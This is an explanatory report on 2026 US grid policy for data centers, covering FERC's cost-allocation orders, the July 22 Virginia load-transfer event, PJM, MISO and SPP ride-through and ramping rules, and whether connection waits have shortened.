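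This data center has not misled anyone about its demand, but the upgrades cost $180,000 a year for each megawatt it adds, and the charges PJM's rules assign to it recover only $105,000. Even if it guaranteed to pay the ordinary rate for 200 MW, other customers would still pay the $15 million. The advocates asked FERC to clarify which costs the agreements would cover and to require owners to promptly credit the payments to the customers who had paid the extra cost.

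The advocates also doubt that published cost data would be enough for states to protect households, because a state can divide only the costs that PJM assigns to suppliers within its borders. Maryland can't charge a data center in Virginia for part of Maryland's costs, even if PJM clearly identifies that data center as the cause. A state also can't move costs from one transmission customer to another.

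The advocates are right about this limit, though it matters more in some places than others. If one utility supplies everyone in a zone, its state can raise the data center's rates and lower household rates to match. Where several suppliers share a zone, or a regional project crosses state lines, only a change to the federal tariff can shift the cost. FERC wrote in June that it did not intend to "call into question" existing regional cost allocation methods, so its proposed remedy would not make that change.

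FERC paused the PJM case in August without deciding the issue. PJM said at the time that its filing would take account of the requests for clarification and rehearing. It is unconfirmed whether FERC has since ruled on the challenge.

Maryland is also challenging the regional costs in a separate complaint, filed on May 7. The state argues that PJM's rules unlawfully assigned Maryland customers $2 billion of the $22 billion cost of projects that came through PJM's competitive regional process over three years. That would add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills in the next decade, the American Public Power Association reported. FERC's June order could strengthen the complaint, according to Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*, but it is unclear whether Maryland could recover costs PJM has already assigned.

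### What Microsoft and PowerHouse Hillwood object to

Microsoft has signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and says it is willing to pay for the infrastructure its data centers need. But it opposed ATC's agreements in Wisconsin, Utility Dive reported in August. ATC and Wisconsin Electric negotiated them without Microsoft, the customer the agreements are meant to serve.

Microsoft told FERC that the minimum charge agreement had no mechanism to keep Wisconsin Electric's other retail customers from paying for the new equipment. It also said large customers could pay twice. This might happen if Microsoft covered the minimum charge and Wisconsin Electric then billed it for the same lines through ordinary retail rates.

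Microsoft called the early termination fee a windfall for ATC. It also questioned ATC's plan to recover the cost of construction work in progress, which would let ATC start charging for the project before finishing it. ATC responded that its agreements protect existing customers and are "directly responsive" to FERC's June orders. Wisconsin's utility commission called the agreements better than past practice but "far from fully responsive" to FERC's order.

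The dispute exposes a weakness in FERC's model. FERC wants the agreement to bind the supplier that takes transmission service, because the supplier is the transmission owner's customer. In Wisconsin, the supplier and the owner are affiliates, and the supplier may be able to pass its costs on to Microsoft. Adding MISO would bring in an independent third party but still wouldn't give the data center a say. FERC has asked whether an agreement signed directly by the data center could replace one with its supplier, if it protected other customers at least as well.

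PowerHouse Hillwood, a joint venture developing a data center in Illinois, and ComEd disagree over when the venture had to pay a security deposit. PowerHouse Hillwood, which has also sued, says ComEd asked FERC to cancel their transmission agreement and canceled a retail agreement that was awaiting state approval. The company told FERC that agreements vary among Exelon's utilities and that ComEd could use its monopoly power "as a bludgeon" until FERC requires standard terms.

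ComEd may have had good reason to insist on the deposit. If a utility starts building before it has financial security, its other customers could end up paying for an abandoned project. But a developer that dislikes the terms cannot connect its site through a competing transmission owner. Power plant developers face the same problem, which is partly why FERC has standard agreements for them.

### Whether these agreements speed up a connection

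Negotiating each agreement separately seems to delay connections, at least when the parties disagree. PowerHouse Hillwood may have to start again, and Microsoft asked FERC to appoint a settlement judge, which would add another round of talks. Microsoft argued that it had to be involved in the terms to get a timely connection. There is little public evidence on how long an agreement takes when nobody objects.

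A signed agreement can save time. The utility can order equipment with less risk that the customer will back out, and PJM is more likely to count the project in the forecast it uses to plan the grid. The cost of the collateral should also discourage developers from signing for several sites when they intend to build only one.

In Pennsylvania, an August 18 order from Governor Josh Shapiro lets data centers above 25 MW get a faster state permitting review if they meet certain standards. One standard is a commitment to pay all the costs they cause, including transmission and network upgrades, Utility Dive reported. The order doesn't speed up the utility's work, so it helps most where permits are the main cause of delay.

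A standard federal agreement would probably shorten negotiations by settling the deposit date and the formula for the minimum payment in advance. The parties would still have to agree on the cost of the upgrades and arrange the collateral. For a small developer, finding a bank willing to guarantee $300 million could take longer than a 90-day study.

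## Keeping data centers connected during grid faults

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a transmission line failed in northern Virginia. Within about 90 seconds, data centers using nearly 4,000 MW, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors, switched from the grid to their own backup generators, even though the grid could still supply them. Wharton (2026) reports in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that PJM had never experienced a larger event of this kind.

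A month earlier, FERC had asked PJM why its tariff had no ride-through or ramp rate requirements for large loads. Ride-through is the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, and the ramp rate is how fast a site's demand rises or falls. SPP's operating rules for large loads are already in force. PJM and MISO have proposed rules that data centers would have to meet to connect.

### What happened on July 22

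The line belonged to Dominion, the local utility. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, one of a pair of wires pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it. The sleeve had apparently overheated because bolts had been tightened incorrectly. The loose wire caused a short circuit, and circuit breakers cut off the line within two or three cycles, or at most a twentieth of a second.

Many faults are temporary, so breakers automatically reconnect a line after a fault. This fault persisted, and each reconnection caused another short circuit. According to Dominion's timeline, the line faulted about six times in 81 seconds. Each fault would have briefly lowered the voltage nearby.

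The first group of data centers, with 2,970 MW of demand, disconnected from the grid three seconds after the third failed attempt to reconnect the line. This raised the voltage. Heavy current lowers the voltage along a line, so utilities use devices such as capacitors to raise it. When the current suddenly falls, the capacitors push the voltage too high. The high voltage then caused a second group, with 1,099 MW of demand, to disconnect.

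The two groups add up to more than the net loss. PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, or about 3.8%, as Utility Dive reported, while Dominion estimated its own loss at 3,869 MW. PJM recorded almost the whole drop by 7:56:45, nearly a minute before the time Dominion gave for the second group. Dominion planned to finish a formal analysis of the cause in September.

Because demand had dropped suddenly, power plants were producing too much electricity, and the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092. Much of the surplus flowed to neighboring regions, and PJM's net exports jumped from about 2,100 MW to 5,300 MW in half a minute. PJM's operators ordered power plants to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The limit is 30 minutes under the mandatory reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

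To lower the voltage, automatic equipment and operators disconnected capacitors, which raise it, and Dominion switched on reactors, which reduce it. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

It is unclear how close the grid came to serious trouble. In August, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reported no significant reliability impacts. By November, when PJM was asking FERC to approve new rules, it described such events as "serious threats" to the grid (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026).

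The trend supports PJM's concern more strongly than the latest July event does alone. Similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 each involved about 1,500 MW, less than half as much. PJM now serves about 10 GW of data centers and similar loads and expects far more by 2030. The two main clusters in northern Virginia can already draw about 6,400 MW if they peak together, so a fault there could disconnect considerably more load than the latest event did.

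### Why data centers disconnect

Data center owners design their electrical systems to protect computers. Batteries usually carry the servers through a short loss of voltage, and generators take over if the problem lasts. For the owner, switching to backup power too early uses some fuel, but switching too late could damage equipment or interrupt customers. Others bear most of the cost to the grid, so the owner has little reason to wait.

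Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centers are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. The breakers cleared the July fault correctly, and PJM expects customers to stay connected through such faults.

Some sites also have equipment that counts voltage dips and switches to backup power after a certain number within a set period. This can be sensible for one building, because repeated dips may mean its supply is failing. But when a line reconnects several times, many data centers with similar settings can reach their limit at the same moment. The timing of the first loss in July fits this explanation, although PJM has said only that the cause was "likely" the sites' ride-through performance.

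Grid operators have dealt with a similar problem with wind and solar farms. The electronics connecting those farms to the grid were often set to disconnect them during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those generators in 2019, but PJM wants binding rules for data centers.

### What PJM would require

PJM filed its proposal on November 16, separately from its plan for a joint study of power plants and large loads. The proposal covers computational loads of 50 MW or more, such as data centers and cryptocurrency mines. PJM asked for the rules to take effect on January 16, 2027.

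PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated September 1, is the most detailed public version of the limits, though the filed limits may differ. The draft applies to sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more and gives the minimum time they would have to stay connected in each voltage range.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must stay connected |
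|---|---|
| Above 120% | No minimum |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

A site also has to keep using power during a fault or resume quickly afterward. If a fault cuts the voltage to 60% of normal, a 300 MW data center may reduce its demand in proportion, to 180 MW. It must return to at least 270 MW within two seconds after the voltage recovers. If the voltage falls below 50%, the site may reduce its demand as far as it needs to, but the same two-second deadline applies. If the voltage drops below 35%, cooling equipment may shut down, and the deadline does not apply to that part of the site's demand.

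The frequency limits are probably easier to meet. Sites would have to stay connected indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, and for a total of 299 seconds in any ten minutes at somewhat higher or lower frequencies. The July peak of 60.092 hertz was well inside the normal range.

The rule on counting dips may matter more than the voltage table. Each short circuit in July lasted no more than 0.05 seconds, a fifth of the shortest time in the table. Under the table, a data center that judged each dip separately would have had to stay connected, however deep the dip was. PJM's draft would therefore prohibit data centers from switching to backup power based only on the number of dips. A site whose equipment has to count dips would have to withstand at least six in 90 seconds, which is close to what happened in July.

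PJM says its standards would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them. This is plausible for the first group of data centers but less certain for the second. The standards allow sites to disconnect if the voltage stays between 110% and 120% of normal for more than a second, and how high it rose at each site is unconfirmed. But if the first group had stayed connected, the voltage would probably not have risen enough to make the second group disconnect.

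Transmission owners could set stricter limits than PJM's. In *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, PJM engineers Egan and Choi (2026) describe two existing local rules. Dominion requires certain large loads to withstand at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. American Electric Power requires large customers to withstand at least two consecutive voltage excursions. It is unconfirmed whether Dominion's rule applied to the sites that disconnected from the grid in July.

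### MISO's filing and SPP's limit on ramping

MISO filed its own requirements on August 28, in partial response to FERC's June order. Companies that take transmission service for large loads would have to give MISO technical models of each site and real-time and day-ahead demand forecasts. Computational loads would also need instruments that take precise, time-stamped measurements of the grid. After an event like the one in July, engineers could use the measurements to work out which sites disconnected first and why.

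MISO would also set ride-through and ramping limits for computational loads, whose demand can change in a "rapid and coordinated" way, Howland reported. The numbers in the filing are unconfirmed, but a draft that Egan and Choi compared with PJM's would give sites one second to recover after a fault, half the time PJM would allow. MISO was also considering a limit on how much demand a site could switch on at once, according to spring workshop slides published by ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers.

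Ramping limits address changes in demand while the grid is operating normally. Thousands of chips training an AI model may start and stop together, which can swing a site's demand by many megawatts in seconds. Power plants cannot always adjust their output that quickly.

Since January 15, 2026, SPP has limited how fast each site can change its demand to 20 MW per minute in normal operation. If computing demand at a 300 MW site suddenly fell by 100 MW, the site would have to spread the drop in its grid demand over five minutes, for example by charging batteries. Thirteen such sites, with a total demand of 3,900 MW, could change their combined demand by at most 260 MW in a minute. Data centers in Virginia dropped about 15 times that much in a minute and a half.

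A ramping limit alone would not have prevented the July event, because protective equipment acts far faster than demand normally changes. But it could smooth the sites' return to the grid. If every site comes back at full demand as soon as the voltage looks normal, operators face the opposite imbalance, with demand suddenly exceeding generation.

The limit also conflicts somewhat with interruptible service, which is useful only if customers cut their demand promptly. SPP can order faster cuts, and Climate Solutions Law reports that SPP is developing minimum ramp rates for them. A site with this service may need equipment that can change its demand slowly in normal operation and quickly in an emergency.

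PJM left ramping out of its November filing and planned to develop a limit in early 2027. In California, CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026), an early draft from June, covers ride-through and ramping. It is unconfirmed whether CAISO included them in its November filing.

| | PJM | MISO | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Computational loads of 50 MW or more | For ride-through and ramping, loads above 50 MW with at least 25 MW of computing equipment | Loads of 50 MW or more above 69 kilovolts, or 10 MW or more at lower voltages |
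| Time to recover after a fault | 2 seconds in the September draft | 1 second in a draft | Not confirmed |
| Ramping limit | Planned for 2027 | Included; number not confirmed | 20 MW per minute |
| Existing sites | Must comply, with at least a year to do so | Some protection; details not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Status on December 6, 2026 | Proposed; January 16, 2027 start requested | Proposed; December 4, 2026 start requested; FERC ruling not confirmed | In force since January 15, 2026 |

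### Whether existing data centers should comply

All the data centers that disconnected from the grid in July were already operating, so a rule that covered only new sites would leave that risk in place. PJM would give existing sites until January 16, 2028, or one year after they begin commercial operation, whichever is later, to comply. Under the September draft, the same deadline would apply to projects that had started a utility study, signed an agreement or begun construction before the rules took effect. PJM could shorten the deadline to 90 days or less for an existing site that was contributing to a serious reliability problem.

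Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, instead exempts sites that were operating or had approval to energize by November 14, 2025, as well as some with signed agreements. MISO's proposal would also protect existing and nearly complete commercial arrangements, but how far this would exempt operating sites from the ride-through rules is unconfirmed.

PJM's approach makes more sense for northern Virginia, where so much of the load is already connected. It may be harder to reconcile with FERC's wish not to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. PJM can argue that a year is a reasonable transition period and that adjusting a site's protective settings does not change the price or amount of power in its contract. That argument is weaker for a site that would have to replace equipment.

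### The national standard

Data centers do not currently have to follow NERC's reliability standards. On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file standards for computational loads by December 31. NERC had already planned to file by then, but the order made the deadline mandatory (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks*, 2026). NERC submitted a proposal in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

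NERC's first phase focuses on what utilities must require of new sites, including data for computer models, tests before a site opens and detailed monitoring. It was not expected to include minimum voltage or frequency ride-through limits. PJM (2026) told its members in July that those needed more technical work. They are likely to follow in 2027.

NERC's draft rules would also require owners and operators of large computational sites to register with NERC, which would fill a gap in PJM's approach. PJM's draft makes the company that buys transmission service responsible for the data center's compliance, but in a state such as Pennsylvania that company may be an electricity retailer with no control over the site's electrical equipment.

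### Objections and possible delays

We have not confirmed any formal objection from the data center industry to PJM's ride-through filing. Comments would be due on December 7 under FERC's usual schedule, so companies may not have filed them yet. We also have not confirmed how the industry responded to MISO's August proposal.

Judging by the drafts, companies may dispute the deadlines. PJM said in September that it was exploring extensions to the one-year and 90-day deadlines, which suggests it expects some sites to have trouble meeting them. ERCOT will not fully enforce its rule for voltages between 50% and 80% of normal until 2028. Companies with sites in several regions may also object to recovery times that differ by region, especially since transmission owners in PJM could add stricter limits.

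The new rules probably won't delay many data centers that are due to open soon. Under PJM's draft, a 300 MW project that began its utility study in 2026 and opened in 2029 would have until 2030 to comply, so it could start drawing power before it met the rules. A project that applied after the rules took effect would have to show compliance before connecting, but it would usually have at least two years before opening, so its developer could choose suitable equipment from the start.

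Changing standards are a greater risk. A developer that orders power equipment in early 2027 might meet PJM's first rules but not the later ramping limit or NERC's ride-through standard. PJM also plans to develop a broader set of design requirements in the second quarter of 2027 and seek its members' endorsement in the third. Developers could reduce the risk by buying equipment with adjustable settings, but they would still need to prove to the utility that the whole site behaves as promised. If the manufacturer cannot supply an accurate model, providing that proof could delay energization even when the substation and lines are ready.

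## Whether data centers are being connected faster

No data center is confirmed to have drawn power sooner because of FERC's June orders. The operators' responses to those orders are still proposals, and the large-load procedures already in force predate them. Some of these earlier reforms have sped up studies, at least for power plants in MISO. Their effect on when data centers open is unknown, because there are no confirmed figures for any of the six regions on how long large loads wait between applying and first receiving power.

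### Three ways to time a connection

Study time runs from the application to the study results. Agreement time continues until the parties sign a contract, and energization time continues until the site first draws power. A company with a finished building and no electricity cares most about energization time, but the new rules mostly set deadlines for studies.

In November 2025, PJM commented that SPP's planned 90-day study would end at the agreement stage, with "No shovel" in the ground. PJM added that SPP could take longer if it gave notice, and that some analyses put the whole process at more than a year if certain delays occurred. PJM was right about what the 90 days cover, though it had a reason to stress the delays because it was questioning a proposed federal deadline at the time.

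MISO reports that the first phase of studies for its 2022 group of power plants, 778 requests in all, took 93 business days. That count seems to cover only the work done with MISO's new software, which it started using in February 2025. The phase began in March 2023, so developers waited about two years longer than the reported 93 days.

Energization can also be a misleading end point for measuring connection time, because large sites often start with a small part of their full demand. Utility Dive reports that a group of 17 large loads in Texas is expected to take about five years to reach full demand. A 300 MW data center that draws its first 20 MW in 2027 would count as energized that year, even if it had to wait until 2032 for the rest.

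### Which rules could have made a difference by now

| Rule | Status on December 6, 2026 | Could it have shortened a wait yet? |
|---|---|---|
| SPP large-load study | In force since January 15, 2026 | Yes, for studies and agreements |
| SPP generation assessment | In force since January 15, 2026 | Yes, for studies and agreements |
| SPP conditional service | In force since July 1, 2026 | Yes, for energization, if the substation is ready |
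| MISO Expedited Project Review | In force before the June orders | Yes, for approval of transmission projects |
| MISO parallel study and zero-injection agreement | Proposed; FERC rulings not confirmed | No confirmed use |
| PJM interim non-firm service | Ordered by FERC; acceptance of terms and start date not confirmed | No confirmed use |
| PJM one-year joint study | Proposed; would start in late 2027 | No |
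| ISO New England study | Proposed; would start June 1, 2027 | No |
| NYISO and CAISO filings | Proposed | No |

PJM's one-year study cannot have shortened anything, because FERC has not approved it and the first group of projects would not finish until 2029.

FERC had accepted all three SPP rules before it issued the June 18 orders, and MISO's expedited review is even older. If SPP's connection times improved in 2026, that will be mainly because of SPP's own reforms. The orders could still push other regions to adopt similar reforms. In July, Majkut and colleagues compared the six operators' existing rules with FERC's five areas of reform and found the rules plausibly adequate in only 6 of the 30 combinations of operator and reform area. They expected the changes to come piecemeal over several years.

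### The waiting times on record

Majkut and colleagues write that developers in some regions must now wait up to seven years to bring a data center or similar facility online, the longest wait in the published figures. They do not name the regions or say how many projects the figure covers, and a maximum is a poor guide to the typical wait.

Most of the other figures cover a single step.

| Region | Step timed | Sample | Time | Period |
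|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some US regions, not named | Bringing a large load online | Not given | Up to seven years | Published July 2026 |
| MISO | Expedited review of a transmission project | One project, in Glencoe, Minnesota | About two months | October to December 2025 |
| MISO | Transmission study, then generation study | Not given | 180 days or more | August 2026 estimate |
| MISO | First phase of power plant studies | 202 requests | 54 business days | 2025 group |
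| PJM | Stability studies | Not given | About six months | November 2025 estimate |
| SPP | Large-load study | No results confirmed | 90-day target | Since January 2026 |

None of these figures allows a comparison of large-load connections before and after June 2026. A fair comparison would use the same region, projects of similar size and the same start and end points. SPP's target comes closest to having an earlier figure to compare it with. Casey Cathey, SPP's vice president for engineering, said on SPP's blog that customers need realistic study results and that SPP should "not take two years to do them". His remark describes the problem but does not give an average length for past large-load studies.

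#### Why there are so few figures

Utilities handle most applications for a physical connection, and one may measure the wait from the first inquiry and another from a complete application. PJM has no regional queue in which to record these dates. FERC's suggested database of network upgrades would not by itself show how long each customer waited.

Records for power plants are much better because FERC's Orders No. 845 and 2023 require operators to publish study times. SPP (2026) publishes them every quarter, and its report for the first quarter of 2026 listed seven groups of power plant studies as active or pending, the oldest from 2018. SPP counts unfinished studies that are already overdue when it calculates the share of late studies, so leaving the hardest studies unfinished does not lower that share. A similar report for large loads would largely show how long their studies take.

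Energization would take longer to measure, and the first results could be too optimistic. Suppose ten data centers apply in January 2026. Three need only a substation and open after 18 months, while seven need new lines and open after 60 months. At the end of 2027, the average wait among the open sites would be 18 months, but the average for all ten would eventually be about 47 months. Early figures should therefore include the projects still waiting.

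### SPP's first year

SPP's large-load study is the best place to look for early evidence. It took effect on January 15 (FERC, 2026), so by December 6 it had been available for 325 days, more than three times as long as a study should take. A customer that submitted a complete application by early September should have its study results by now.

SPP aims to complete these studies within 90 days, but the share it has completed on time is unconfirmed, as are the total numbers of applications received and studies completed. The process has probably had some applicants, since many large loads asked to connect in earlier years.

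The companion process for nearby power plants has also had time to produce results. A repeat study would add 30 to 60 days, according to LexBlog's *FERC continues shaping the future of data center use* (2026). Even after one repeat study, a developer that applied in January with complete documents could have had a draft agreement by the end of June, though it would still have to build the plant.

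Conditional service could have had a faster effect. A data center that had a finished substation and was waiting only for a distant line or a power plant could in principle have started soon after SPP introduced the service in July. The number of customers using it is unconfirmed. If SPP published that number and the date each customer would otherwise have received firm service, it would be possible to calculate the months saved.

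### MISO's surge in urgent projects

MISO has reported more, though its figures cover transmission projects that serve large loads rather than the loads themselves. In December 2025, MISO (2025) announced that it had finished analyzing 11 expedited projects, which would serve 2,350 MW of new load and address other reliability needs. By then, utilities were submitting projects for the 2026 plan. RTO Insider's *expedited project review* page reported 43 requests supporting almost 14 GW of load, and then 50 in early January. By June 2, the total load for the 2026 plan had reached 26.4 GW, and MISO had approved projects to support about two-thirds of it.

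MISO was therefore already approving many urgent projects before FERC acted. The increase from 0.1 GW in 2020 shows that many more utilities need the expedited route and that MISO can handle a much larger volume. It does not show whether each review has become faster, because the total would also rise if MISO approved more projects and each took as long as before.

MISO has changed the review to save time. In *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc*, its May reply to a complaint from a group of utilities, MISO said it now prepares new study models every other month. The models include the expedited projects it has already approved, and MISO studies some large loads together to see their combined effect. It can recommend simple projects for approval as often as monthly. A utility that narrowly misses one round should therefore not have to wait long for the next.

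Approval is still an early step. RTO Insider reported that one expedited substation project in Indiana led to several hundred million dollars of additional upgrades. In such cases, a quick review helps the utility learn early how much it has to build, but the customer may still wait a long time. The amount of approved load already drawing power is unconfirmed.

### What PJM's yearly review can show

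The main public source on planned data centers in PJM is the annual review of large loads for its demand forecast. Twelve utilities presented their expected large loads to a PJM committee on September 29, PJM Inside Lines reported. PJM required them to let state or local regulators comment on the numbers first. For the first time, it also hired an outside consultant, Charles River Associates, to assess how fast data center demand is likely to grow and what might limit it. PJM planned to present its decisions in November, but the results are unconfirmed.

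The review can show how much load utilities expect and how much of it is firmly committed. Comparing several years of submissions could also reveal delays. If a utility expects a 300 MW site to open in 2028 and a year later expects it to open in 2030, the project has slipped two years. The comparison works only if the utility identifies the site the same way each time.

The review cannot show how long a connection takes, because PJM runs it to forecast demand, which does not require knowing when a customer applied or received its study. A later opening date also does not show who caused the delay, since the utility may be waiting for a transformer or the developer may have lost a tenant.

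A lower forecast does not show that connections are slowing either. PJM cut its near-term forecast in January 2026 partly because it had become stricter about which projects to count. A large volume of signed contracts also does not show that sites are opening quickly. PPL Electric, a Pennsylvania utility, told investors in August that it had service agreements for about 20.7 GW of potential data center load, according to Utility Dive. Those customers have reached the second of the three end points, but the figure does not include how long they took to get there or when they will open.

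National growth figures also don't show whether data centers are being connected faster. Goldman Sachs forecast in May that US data centers' power demand would rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, according to Utility Dive. If that happens, much of the new load will come from data centers that applied long before FERC's orders. Utilities can also connect more data centers every year while each one waits as long as before, or longer.

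### How much time a faster study can save

Suppose a data center needs a 24-month study followed by 48 months of construction, so it opens 72 months after its developer applies. If the grid operator halves the study to 12 months, the total wait falls by only 17%, to 60 months. A 90-day study would reduce the wait to 51 months, but it can't fall below 48 months unless construction also takes less time.

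Interruptible service could save more time. Suppose a new line accounts for most of the construction time, and the substation alone takes 18 months. If the grid has room for the data center in most hours, the site can open on interruptible service when the substation is ready and switch to firm service when the line is finished.

| Case | Study | First power | Firm service for the full 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
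| Original process | 24 months | Month 72 | Month 72 |
| Faster study | 12 months | Month 60 | Month 60 |
| Original study with interruptible service | 24 months | Month 42 | Month 72 |
| Faster study with interruptible service | 12 months | Month 30 | Month 60 |

In this example, interruptible service alone brings first power forward by 30 months, compared with 12 months for the faster study. Interruptible service would save no time if the substation took as long as the line.

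The opening date also depends on when the developer finishes construction. If the developer waited for the study results before starting 30 months of construction, the site in the last row would open in month 42 instead of month 30. Starting earlier would avoid the delay, but the developer would have to spend heavily on a building before knowing when it could get power.

A faster study saves less time if the utility would have used the study period to buy equipment or obtain permits. A one-year construction delay would cancel the time saved by halving the study, leaving the total at 72 months.

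Negotiations could use up some of the time that interruptible service saves. Utility Dive reported in June that Silicon Valley Power, which serves 58 data centers in California, insists on full control of the customer's circuit breaker in return for a faster connection. Anuja Ratnayake of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research group, said data center operators find this hard to accept because a sudden loss of power could damage their hardware. They would prefer to reduce demand gradually. EPRI and its partners, including the chipmaker Nvidia, planned to open a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, in late 2026 to test flexible computing at full scale. Results from that site could make both sides more willing to agree, but its opening is unconfirmed.

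### Delays the orders do not remove

#### Lines and power plants

New regional lines are among the slowest parts of a connection. MISO told FERC in May that lines it opens to competitive bidding typically enter service six to ten years after it plans them. If a data center needed such a line for firm service, cutting its study from 24 months to 12 would shorten the total wait by only about 8% to 13%.

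The utilities that complained about bidding argue that it adds 16 to 20 months. MISO says the process takes about 8 to 20 months, from its board's approval of a line to a signed agreement with the developer. It doubts that bidding always delays a line, because planners set the opening date before they know whether the project will go out to bid. The only competitively bid line in service opened six months early, but one line is weak evidence. MISO says its other competitive projects remain on schedule, but most of them are unfinished. Urgent reliability projects and upgrades to existing lines can avoid bidding, so it probably affects few data centers directly.

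Faster studies of new power plants achieve little if construction is the bottleneck, and in MISO they have not cleared the backlog of unbuilt plants. By May 2026, projects with signed connection agreements but no finished plant totaled 86 GW, up from 76 GW a quarter earlier. Half of that capacity belonged to projects that reported delays. Some of the increase may reflect faster studies, since MISO can sign agreements more quickly than developers can build. MISO expected a record 14.7 GW of new capacity in 2026, up from 10.7 GW in 2025, but data centers that depend on the unbuilt plants may still have to wait for them.

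#### Substations and equipment

Even a small substation can take longer to build than to review. If MISO had approved the Glencoe project immediately and the utility had kept to the same 11-month construction schedule, the substation would not have been ready until around the end of August, months after the customer hoped to open.

The effect of equipment shortages is harder to measure. Utility Dive lists power equipment and labor among the industry's concerns, and PJM asked Charles River Associates to consider material shortages in its assessment. Current delivery times for large transformers and circuit breakers in the six regions are unconfirmed, so the number of months they add is unknown. A late transformer can hold up a site that needs nothing else, but it makes no difference if the line it connects to will take another two years.

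FERC's orders could speed up connections indirectly by making engineers consider technologies that get more capacity out of existing lines. The orders do not increase the supply of transformers or of workers to install them.

#### Permits and political decisions

States and local governments decide where developers may build, and many have become more cautious. At least 81 cities and counties had moratoriums on data center development in August, according to a National League of Cities database that Utility Dive cited. Under Pennsylvania's August order, the state will not consider an application from a developer that does not accept its standards until the developer has every local permit and any water approvals it needs. An official at a Pennsylvania conservation group suggested that speculative developers would not want to spend five years on permits, though that figure was a prediction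 about the new policy rather than a measured wait.

Texas is the clearest example of a place where finished studies have not led to connections, although FERC's June orders do not cover its main grid. In August, the 17 large loads mentioned earlier had passed every stage of the grid operator's process except final approval to energize. They planned to start drawing power later in 2026 and to reach a total of about 6.6 GW. Governor Greg Abbott then paused new data center connections while the operator audited hundreds of proposals, and better study methods would not have helped the 17 projects during that pause. The operator aimed to file its audit by December 10 and said it would miss an April 2027 deadline for its first regional study of large loads.

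#### Delays on the customer's side

Some data centers will open late even if the utility finishes on time. Utility Dive reports that projected growth in electricity demand far exceeds what the supply of chips could support, so a developer may have power before it has the computers to use it. Counting the months from application to energization would make this delay look like a slow grid connection. Useful statistics would therefore also record when the utility was ready to deliver power.
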